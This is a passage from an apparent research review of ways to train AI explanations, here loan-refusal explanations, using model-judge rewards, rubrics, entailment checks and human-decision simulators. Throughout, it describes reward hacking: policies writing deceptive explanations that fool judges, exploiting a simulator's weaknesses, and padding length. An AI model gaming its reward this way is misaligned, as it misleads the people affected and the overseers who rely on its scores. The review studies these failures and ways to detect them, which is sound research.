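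The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses with a known preference. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the preferred response the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out a flawed response, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate flaws. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer rubrics.

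They also trained three small policies with rubrics from five methods. Policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics scored highest on 13 of 15 measurements. This is only indirect evidence that these policies hacked the reward less, because they did not report whether scores from the training judge and a reference judge diverged during training. The training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and the final judge, GPT-4.1, also came from the same provider and may share weaknesses.

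### Judges that rate for the right reasons

A judge may choose the same explanation as people because of a feature that the policy can easily fake. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, looked for this by comparing judges' reasons with experts' reasons. They took experts' written comparisons of pairs of answers and had GPT-5 split each one into separate points. A judge compared the same two answers and listed five reasons. Another model then matched the judge's reasons to the expert's points, using each reason at most once. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the expert's points that the judge's reasons matched:

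RC = (1/N) Σ (total match score / number of expert's points)

Each match scores between 0 and 1, and N is the number of comparisons.

In one comparison, the two answers were sets of advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. The expert made four points, including that the first answer broke the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the second answer, as the expert had. o3's reasons matched three of the expert's points, while o3-mini's matched none. One of o3-mini's reasons was that the second answer described its advertisements as under 100 characters. A policy could earn credit from such a judge by claiming to meet the limit even if it didn't.

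The highest rationale consistency among 19 models was about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 on this measure, although the two chose the experts' preferred answers about equally often.

Rewarding a judge only for choosing the right answer can make its reasons worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge this way, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They then multiplied the reward for the right choice by a reward for matching the expert's reasons, and consistency rose to 0.37. When they added the two rewards instead, the judge's reasons were inconsistent with its choice 16.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% when they multiplied them.

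The improvement carried over poorly to other raters. On creative-writing comparisons by a different group of people, the combined reward raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25. The bank would therefore probably need to collect reasons from its own applicants, which costs more than collecting ratings.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also used the judges to train policies. The policy trained with the judge that learned from reasons scored 69.1% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, and the policy trained with the judge that learned only from choices scored 62.0%. The higher score does not show that the judge trained on reasons is harder to exploit, because a deceptive policy in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues scored even higher on the same section. A judge could also learn to list the reasons people give while still choosing on other grounds.

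At Apple, Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, had a judge learn to write comments that help predict human ratings. A large model first commented on each text, criterion by criterion. A small rating model learned to predict the human rating from the text and the comments. Another small model learned to write the comments, at first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

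R = log p(human rating | text, comments)

where p is the rating model's probability. If one set of comments leads the rating model to put 0.6 on the rating a person gave, the reward is −0.51. If another set leads it to put only 0.2 on that rating, the reward is −1.61.

The table compares the finished system with judges that received only a prompt and with a judge trained on the same ratings without comments. The figures are Spearman correlations with human ratings.

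| Ratings of | Best prompted judge | Trained without comments | Trained with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of summaries | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Success in eliciting harmful instructions | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Books, by individual readers | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Quality of generated images | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

For summaries and images, the advantage over the best prompted judge could be due to chance. The results also don't show that the comments contain the reasons behind people's ratings. The reward measures only whether comments make the rating easier to predict, so the commenting model could learn to signal the rating through its choice of words.

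The researchers asked another language model whether the comments were useful. It rated 98% of those on summaries as useful, but it also rated 68% as useful after the researchers replaced parts of the comments with generic text. Nobody trained a policy on the finished judge's ratings, so we don't know how well the judge resists reward hacking.

### A check outside the rating

The bank could also reward something other than a judge's opinion. Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, did this for explanations of why an answer to a university multiple-choice question is correct. A small model estimated the probability that the explanation entails the answer, meaning that if the explanation is true, the answer must be too. A language model rated quality from 1 to 5. In the simpler version of the method, the combined score is

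H = 0.5 × entailment + 0.5 × (quality − 1)/4

A fluent explanation with a quality of 5 but an entailment of 0.1 scores 0.55, while a plainer one with a quality of 3 and an entailment of 0.9 scores 0.70. The researchers used such scores to pair better explanations with worse ones, then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation.

Entailment rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and course. On one biology course, LLaMA-2-13B's entailment rose from 0.06 to 0.32, but training on the quality rating alone raised it to about 0.29, so the entailment test may have added little there. On the same course, training with the combined score lowered Qwen3-8B's entailment from 0.20 to 0.18, and training with either score alone lowered it to 0.14. The model that measured entailment was also part of the reward, so some of the gains may come from exploiting it. Bao and colleagues acknowledge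 this risk and recommend checking with a different model.

Bao and colleagues also report signs that a judge favoured length. GPT-4o-mini compared explanations that LLaMA-2-13B wrote before and after preference training on quality ratings. It chose the earlier, longer ones 69 times out of 100, although their entailment scores were much lower. It also chose its own explanations over shorter ones from the trained Qwen model 95 times out of 100. They attribute both results to length bias, but the second is weak evidence because GPT-4o-mini was judging its own writing and may have explained the answers better. Neither comparison varied length while keeping content the same, and neither involved human judges.

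The bank's false explanation would pass an entailment check. It says that the bank wants two years of credit history and the applicant has 14 months, and the refusal would follow if that were true. To tell the false explanation from the plain one, the bank has to change the factor each one states and rerun its model. It could then keep the judge's rating as the reward if the decision changes, and set the reward to 0 if it doesn't. With the earlier ratings of 6 for the plain explanation, 7 for the false one, 3 for the dense one and 2 for the vague one, the rewards become 6, 0, 3 and 0. The false explanation's advantage falls from 1.21 to −0.90, and the plain one's rises from 0.73 to 1.51.

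This test would give no reward to some true explanations. If an applicant fails two of the bank's limits, an explanation may truthfully name one of them, but correcting that one alone leaves the decision unchanged. The test also doesn't measure whether an applicant can follow the explanation, so the rating is still needed for that.

### A procedure for an explainability reward

The bank could combine these methods in the steps below. "Supported" means an experiment has shown that the step helps on some task, though not on explanations of loan decisions.

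1. **Attack the rubric before training (supported).** One model writes explanations that earn full marks but mislead, and the developers repair the rubric. RubricArmor relies on models to confirm the flaws. Using loan officers who know the real reasons for each refusal is reasoned advice.

2. **Keep judges from other families out of training (partly supported).** Claude's scores revealed a decline that GPT-4o-mini's scores did not. Using two such judges is a precaution, because verdicts can vary greatly. When Qin and colleagues changed only the model that checked for dishonest claims, the share of rubrics they counted as exploited went from 33% with Opus 5 to 76% with GPT-5.6-sol and 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash.

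3. **Compare the judges' scores throughout training (supported).** Every 20 steps, all the judges rate the policy's explanations of the same 200 refusals. The developers look for a training score that rises while a reference score falls. In a run of 600 steps with 256 explanations each, the training judge gives 153,600 ratings and each reference judge about 6,000. Even if a reference judge costs 20 times as much per rating, as Claude roughly did, it costs less in total than the training judge. The self-internalization gap can serve as a further warning sign at little cost.

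4. **Control for length (supported for evaluation, reasoned advice for training).** With one of the policies in the RubricArmor experiments, a rival method had slightly higher win rates until the benchmarks corrected for length or style, and then fell behind. The bank should therefore compare explanations of similar length. During training, a fixed word limit would prevent the policy from earning points by writing more and more.

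5. **Collect new human ratings at several stages (reasoned advice).** Applicants compare explanations of the same refusal from the starting model, the middle of training and the latest version, without knowing which is which. The developers then calculate the judge's agreement with applicants separately for each stage. A fall in agreement is direct evidence that the third premise is failing. Small samples will miss modest changes, since 100 comparisons have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Some applicants should also predict other decisions from the explanations, because their ratings may be misleading.

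6. **Read the explanations and test their reasons (partly supported).** Reading outputs exposed the deceptive refusals that had fooled two judges in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues. Twenty explanations are often enough to find a common trick. If a quarter of all explanations contain it, the chance of seeing none in 20 is about 0.3%. Rerunning the bank's model with the stated factor changed is reasoned advice.

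7. **Set a stopping rule in advance (partly supported).** For example, training stops when either reference judge's score has stayed below its best for three checks in a row, and the developers return to the best earlier version. The results on Rubric Dropout show how much this could save, but they do not test this particular rule. The best of 30 checks may owe something to luck, so the chosen version should face a new set of refusals. It should also beat the starting model with applicants and state false reasons no more often. If no version passes, the bank should keep the model it started with.

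## Explanations trained on model feedback and then tested on people

The bank could also test the argument's conclusion directly by training a model on another model's feedback and testing whether people do better with its explanations. Two studies come close to this, although neither used a judge's rating of clarity as the reward. One rewarded explanations that helped other models infer a hidden decision. The other rewarded explanations that a simulator predicted would lead people to the right choice.

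### Rewarding what a reader can infer

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Model Based Explainable Recommendation with Explainable Quality Reward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used automated rewards to train a language model to explain recommendations. The model was rewarded for mentioning features that suited both the user and the item, and for resembling detailed reviews. They assessed the results with automatic measures and a few examples, not with readers.

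Yu, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Explainable CTR Prediction via LLM Reasoning*, based one of their rewards on what a reader could work out. A language model reads only the explanation and predicts whether the user will like a book. The reward, before scaling, is

R = 1 − |y − s|

where y is 1 if the user liked the book and 0 if not, and s is the predicted probability. If the user liked the book and the model predicted this with a probability of 0.8, the explanation earns 0.8.

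In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to moves in a StarCraft battle game, professional exam questions, mathematics problems and household robots. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, sees the situation but not the decision, because otherwise it could earn a high reward just by stating the decision. Other models then read the situation and the explanation and assign a probability to each possible decision. Each sentence earns the change it makes to the probability of the true one:

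r(sentence k) = p(true decision | first k sentences) − p(true decision | first k − 1 sentences)

Suppose a model assigns refusal a probability of 0.50 before reading the bank's explanation. The probability rises to 0.60 after a sentence stating that repayments take 45% of income, and to 0.95 after one stating that the limit is 40%. The sentences receive rewards of 0.10 and 0.35, equal to these increases. An assurance that the bank had considered all relevant factors would not change the probability, so it would receive no reward. The whole explanation also receives a reward of 1 if the predicted decision is correct.

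Three small models acted as readers. Their probabilities were noisy, so the researchers trained a *flow model* to imitate these readers. A flow model starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into realistic outputs, in this case the probabilities a reader might give. The reward was based on the flow model's average probability for the true decision.

To evaluate the explanations, GPT-4o read them and tried to infer the decisions. The table shows how often it succeeded.

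| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on raw model rewards | Trained on flow rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft moves | 0.582 | 0.640 | 0.764 |
| Professional exam questions | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.772 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.804 |

Raw rewards improved accuracy by 1 to 6 percentage points, and flow rewards by 8 to 18. When the researchers masked any explicit statement of the decision, accuracy with flow rewards fell by only 2 to 4 points, so most of the explanations did more than state the decision.

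The evidence from people is narrower, because *Translate Policy to Language* (ICLR 2026) tested explanations on them only in mathematics and did not include explanations trained on raw rewards. Its abstract nevertheless reports that both human and model evaluators found the flow-trained explanations better than those trained on raw rewards. The human test compared the flow with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and with ReFT, which uses reinforcement learning to improve step-by-step reasoning. Each of 45 people read explanations of three problems. They inferred the right answer from 89.2% of the flow-trained explanations, 63.5% of ReFT's and 59.1% of DPO's.

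Those large differences partly reflect which model was best at mathematics. The "decision" in this task is the correct answer, so a clear explanation that contains a mistake counts as a failure. One problem in the sample questionnaire asks what profit a shopkeeper would have made without a discount. The answer is 38%, but the explanation printed with it gives 33.1%, so someone who followed every step would get the question wrong.

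The methods also differed much more when tested on people than when tested on GPT-4o. On mathematics problems, GPT-4o inferred the answer from 80.4% of the flow-trained explanations and 75.3% of the DPO-trained ones, a gap of about five points, compared with 30 for people. A likely reason is that GPT-4o can solve many of these problems itself and so depends less on the explanation.

The method doesn't require the stated reasons to be the real ones, so the bank's false explanation could still earn a reward if short credit histories usually went with heavy debts.

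### Does the flow remove the judge's errors?

Yang, Zeng and colleagues argue that the flow can recover people's judgements from the models' noisy ones. They assume that a model's reward is a person's reward plus a normally distributed random error, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ_r. The flow starts from random noise whose standard deviation, σ, the researchers choose. Their Theorem 1 states that

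distance(flow, people) ≤ ε + L√n |σ − σ_r|

Here n is the number of possible decisions, ε is the largest distance between the flow's output and the model rewards it was trained on, and L limits how much the flow can magnify differences. The distance between two sets of values is roughly the root-mean-square amount that the values in one would have to move to match the other. If the researchers guess the noise level correctly, σ equals σ_r, so the last term disappears and the flow should match people to within ε.

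A simple case shows that this can't be right. Suppose every applicant would rate an explanation 6, while the judge's ratings scatter around 6 with a standard deviation of 1. A flow with σ = 1 that fits the judge perfectly (ε = 0) will reproduce that scatter, so its output is at a distance of 1 from the applicants' ratings, not 0 as the theorem implies. The theorem also conflicts with the paper's own Lemma 2, where the distance between the model's rewards and people's is √n σ_r, or 1 in this case.

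The error is in the proof, in an appendix. The proof adds up several distances, the last of which is the distance between the model's rewards and people's. It sets this one to zero on the ground that the errors average zero. But the distance depends on the *squared* errors, and their average is nσ_r². With the missing term restored, the bound becomes

distance(flow, people) ≤ ε + √n σ_r + L√n |σ − σ_r|

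This bound is never better than Lemma 2's bound for a method that fits the model's rewards equally well without a flow. The researchers' more general bound, which covers other kinds of noise, includes the missing term. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect the flow to remove noise.

Even a valid result of this kind would not protect the bank from a biased judge, whose errors do more harm than errors that average to zero. If the judge adds a point to every explanation that contains two percentages, its errors do not average to zero, and a flow trained on its ratings will learn to add the point too.

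The flow still raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points over raw rewards. In the theorem, the match between σ and the judge's noise is important, but changing σ² from 0.5 to 5 moved accuracy by less than three points on any task, and not always in the same direction. Removing the attention layer, through which the flow uses the situation and the explanation, had a much larger effect, eliminating more than two-thirds of the flow's advantage over raw rewards on every task.

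Another likely cause is the choice of training examples. The researchers used the true decisions to filter the flow's training data, keeping only explanations that had led a reader model to the right one. Four rival methods still did worse when trained on similarly filtered data, but the researchers did not report a filtered version of the raw-reward method.

The flow seems to have become a better reader than the models it imitated. In one legal question, a customer slips on an egg roll that has been on a restaurant floor for some time. The explanation correctly stressed how long it had been there. A reader model still put 93% on an answer that didn't account for this, while the flow gave its highest score, also 0.93, to the right answer. More generally, when a reader model had failed to infer the decision from an explanation that o1-mini rated sound, the flow picked the true decision about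 80% of the time, compared with only about 5% when o1-mini rated the explanation unsound. The method may be useful, but the evidence for this comes from these experiments, not the theorem.

### Training on people's decisions

Shu and colleagues trained explanations to be useful for decisions, and fitted their reward to what people actually did. Their participants read short social media posts and decided whether a person or an AI had written each one. The human posts came from Reddit and predated the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 produced the AI posts by summarising each human post and writing a new one from the summary. Each explanation was a list of two to six hints beginning "Look for", and did not say whether a person or an AI had written the post.

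The researchers first had three frontier models write hints for 2,712 posts. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers on a public website used the hints to make 21,263 decisions about whether a post was written by a human or an AI. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI ones.

The researchers then trained a *decision simulator* to predict these choices. A copy of Qwen 3.6, whose weights they left unchanged, turns each post and its hints into 5,120 numbers. Five small networks use these numbers to estimate the probability that a person will answer "AI", and the simulator averages their estimates. On posts not used in training, the simulator's log loss was 0.57. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.69. A version given only the posts scored 0.67, so the hints affected people's choices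 in ways the simulator could predict.

The researchers also tested whether the simulator could distinguish between explanations of the same case, as a reward must. Given two sets of hints for one post, it identified the set that led more people to the right answer 64.1% of the time, with half credit for ties. This rose to 72.4% when people's accuracy with the two sets differed by at least 25 points. Each set had only about four human decisions, so part of the remaining error is due to chance.

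The policy, another copy of Qwen 3.6, learned by GRPO with groups of eight sets of hints. The reward was

r = log q

where q is the simulator's probability that a person will choose correctly. The logarithm penalises misleading hints more heavily. A fall in q from 60% to 50% costs 0.18, while a fall from 20% to 10% costs 0.69. The researchers did not test whether this works better than using q itself. They also deducted 0.001 for every token, so an extra 100 tokens cost about as much as a fall in q from 60% to 54%.

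In the final trial, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts. Each person saw one kind of hint or none. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

| Hints | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on people's decisions | 63.8 | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Trained on a model's decisions | 55.2 | 61.9 | 48.3 |
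| Trained to make the policy's own verdict correct | 54.7 | 61.1 | 48.2 |
| Trained on people's preferences | 54.0 | 62.9 | 44.9 |
| Untrained, with examples of helpful and misleading hints | 53.1 | 63.3 | 42.6 |
| Untrained | 51.2 | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| None | 50.2 | 55.0 | 45.4 |

The second row is the closest to training on AI feedback. The researchers followed the same procedure as in the first row, but Qwen 3.6 made the 21,263 decisions instead of people. The resulting hints raised people's accuracy by five points compared with no hints, and the 95% confidence intervals (53.5% to 56.8% with hints, 47.6% to 52.8% without) do not overlap. Training on people's decisions raised accuracy by more than 13 points. The argument's conclusion therefore holds weakly here, since model feedback made the explanations somewhat more useful to people, but most of the possible improvement required data from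 people.

### Preferred hints and useful hints

The fourth row of the table bears on the argument's first premise, that people's ratings measure how good an explanation is. For this version, 1,819 people made 18,891 choices between two sets of hints, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. The training met its goal, since people preferred the new hints to a frontier model's in 62.2% of 550 comparisons. But on AI posts, people were no more accurate with the new hints than with none.

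People's choices between sets of hints suggest why. For some AI posts, one set suggested an AI author and the other a human one. People preferred the set that suggested an AI only 50.8% of the time. When one set was over 50 words longer than the other, they preferred the longer one 58.7% of the time. Someone who can't tell who wrote a post has little basis for judging which hints are right. Refused applicants are in a similar position when they rate a reason they can't check.

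Training on the choices of a judge that agreed perfectly with these people would presumably have produced much the same hints.

### When the judge doesn't need the explanation

When Qwen 3.6 replaced the human readers, it was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people who saw the same hints. Shu and colleagues suggest that the model could already recognise AI writing. If so, its decisions were a poor measure of how much the hints would help someone who could not.

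One of the AI-written posts, about starting a job in embedded systems, says "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint about neatly balanced emotional contrasts suggests an AI author, while a hint about informal, emotional words suggests a human one. On AI posts, people were right 65.3% of the time with hints that suggested an AI and 37.3% with hints that suggested a human. If a model that recognised the post were right 97% of the time with the good hint and 95% with the misleading one, both hints would earn almost the same reward. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which turns even tiny differences in reward into full-sized advantages. The policy would learn from whatever incidental wording had shifted the model's answer by a point or two.

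The bank could easily create the same problem by giving the judge the 40% limit and the applicant's figures, because the judge could then work out the refusal from the vague explanation as well as from the plain one. Reference answers improved agreement with people in the studies of circuits, where the question was whether an explanation was correct. But a judge with this kind of information is a poor substitute for an applicant who doesn't have it. The bank may need one judge with the full file to check whether an explanation is true, and another with only the applicant's information to test whether it is informative.

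Better instructions might make a model behave more like an ordinary reader. The researchers describe Qwen as acting as a human participant, but in the prompt they printed, they only ask it to decide who wrote the post. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) put more effort into imitating readers in *KnowledgeGain*. They had 30 science and engineering students answer six questions about a piece of research before and after reading a news article, an abstract or a social media post about it. They then asked a model to answer as those readers would.

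With a plain prompt, the model's estimate of the share of students who would answer correctly was off by 61 percentage points on average, and it never chose "I do not know". Giving it student personas reduced the error to 60 points, and making it answer from a short memory of the text reduced it to 53. Letting it choose "I do not know" reduced it to 40, and having it state a probability for each option, then sampling the answer from those probabilities, reduced it to 33. By then its proportions of right, wrong and unsure answers were close to the students'. But its estimates of how much readers learned had a correlation of only 0.26 with the real figures, so a simulator can resemble readers on average and still be a weak guide to which text teaches them more.

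The researchers used the simulator to select articles for fine-tuning a small model, without reinforcement learning. Readers then answered questions before and after reading the model's articles. On average, they gained 77.7% of the marks they had missed before reading, compared with 71.9% for articles from a rival system (p = 0.048). Scores rose by nearly the same amount for both systems, 45.7 and 44.6 points. The human test did not include a model fine-tuned on unselected articles, so the fine-tuning itself may explain the advantage. Soós and colleagues also compared readers' learning with ten automatic measures, including a model's ratings of accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, and found no rank correlation above 0.30.

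Another way to make a judge depend on the explanation is to choose a less capable judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a policy to write correct solutions that convinced a much smaller model, the verifier. They also trained the policy to write wrong but convincing solutions, and in each round they trained a new verifier to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones.

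Human contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Solutions from a policy trained only to reach correct answers became harder for the contractors to check. When the researchers used a verifier with about a thousandth of the policy's computing power, the contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. The final solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct.

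A verifier as large as the policy led to solutions that were often correct but hard to check. One with a ten-thousandth of the policy's computing power made training unstable. The researchers suspect that a policy can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, although they could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. A capable verifier may also depend less on clearly written steps.

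The more readable policy solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a drop the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding this drop by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a weaker model can check it. The bank could similarly have one model make lending decisions and a second learn to explain them. The contractors, however, checked whether answers were correct, which is different from understanding why a model made a decision.

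### What the decision simulator rewarded

Fitting the reward to people's behaviour did not fully protect it from the effects of training. The table compares the simulator's predictions with people's unadjusted accuracy in Shu and colleagues' trial.

| Hints trained on | Predicted accuracy (%) | Actual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People's decisions | 71.2 | 63.7 |
| A model's decisions | 55.1 | 55.1 |
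| The policy's own verdicts | 48.4 | 54.7 |
| People's preferences | 51.4 | 54.3 |

The simulator overestimated only the hints from the policy trained on its predictions, as would be expected if that policy had learned to exploit some of the simulator's weaknesses. People still did much better with these hints than with the untrained model's, so this was not reward hacking in the strict sense. The researchers reported only one version of the policy, so it isn't clear whether an earlier version would have helped people more.

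The policy may also have learned to signal the answer more than to teach people how to find it. GPT-5.4 classified hints without seeing the posts, using lists of words that suggested an AI author, such as "balanced" and "polished", or a human one, such as "awkward" and "slang". For AI posts, 81.4% of the hints trained on people's decisions suggested an AI author, compared with less than 40% for every other method. If people were right 65.3% of the time with such hints and 37.3% with the rest, as in the original data, their accuracy would be

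0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% = 60.1%

The actual figure was 60.8%. The calculation is rough because the two datasets contain different hints, but it suggests that the direction of the hints could account for nearly all of the result on AI posts. The reward does not depend on whether a "polished" style is a real sign of AI writing, or on whether the post has that style, so a misleading hint that happens to push people towards the right answer is rewarded as much as a sound one.

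Being able to recognise AI posts was not enough to write useful hints. The policy trained on its own verdicts classified 85.6% of posts correctly, but people who read its hints classified only 54.7% correctly. They would have done far better by following its verdicts, but the researchers withheld verdicts from all seven groups so that people would make up their own minds. The trial therefore doesn't show that explanations are the best way to improve decisions.

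People were assigned to groups at random, but not all the groups were open on the website at the same time, so some of the differences between groups could come from who visited when. The groups also varied in size, from 350 people for the hints trained on a model's decisions to 38 for the untrained hints with examples.

A second experiment makes it less likely that the main gain was due only to timing or topic. The researchers collected 11,615 decisions from 2,413 people about whether a Democrat or a Republican had given a speech in Congress, and trained a new simulator and policy. In a trial with 480 people, accuracy was 61.7% with the trained hints, 51.2% with hints from an untrained model that had seen examples, and 50.7% with no hints. This trial did not include hints trained on a model's decisions or on people's preferences, so only the first task provides evidence that human decisions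 make a better reward than either.

Both tasks had two possible answers, one of them known to be correct. The bank's applicants already know that it refused them, so guessing the decision would be a pointless test. The bank could instead ask people whether an applicant should pay off a car loan or wait a year, and rerun its lending model to find the right answer. To train a simulator at the scale of these experiments, it would need 11,000 to 21,000 such answers from people with little knowledge of lending, because loan officers, like Qwen, might know the right answer without reading the explanation.
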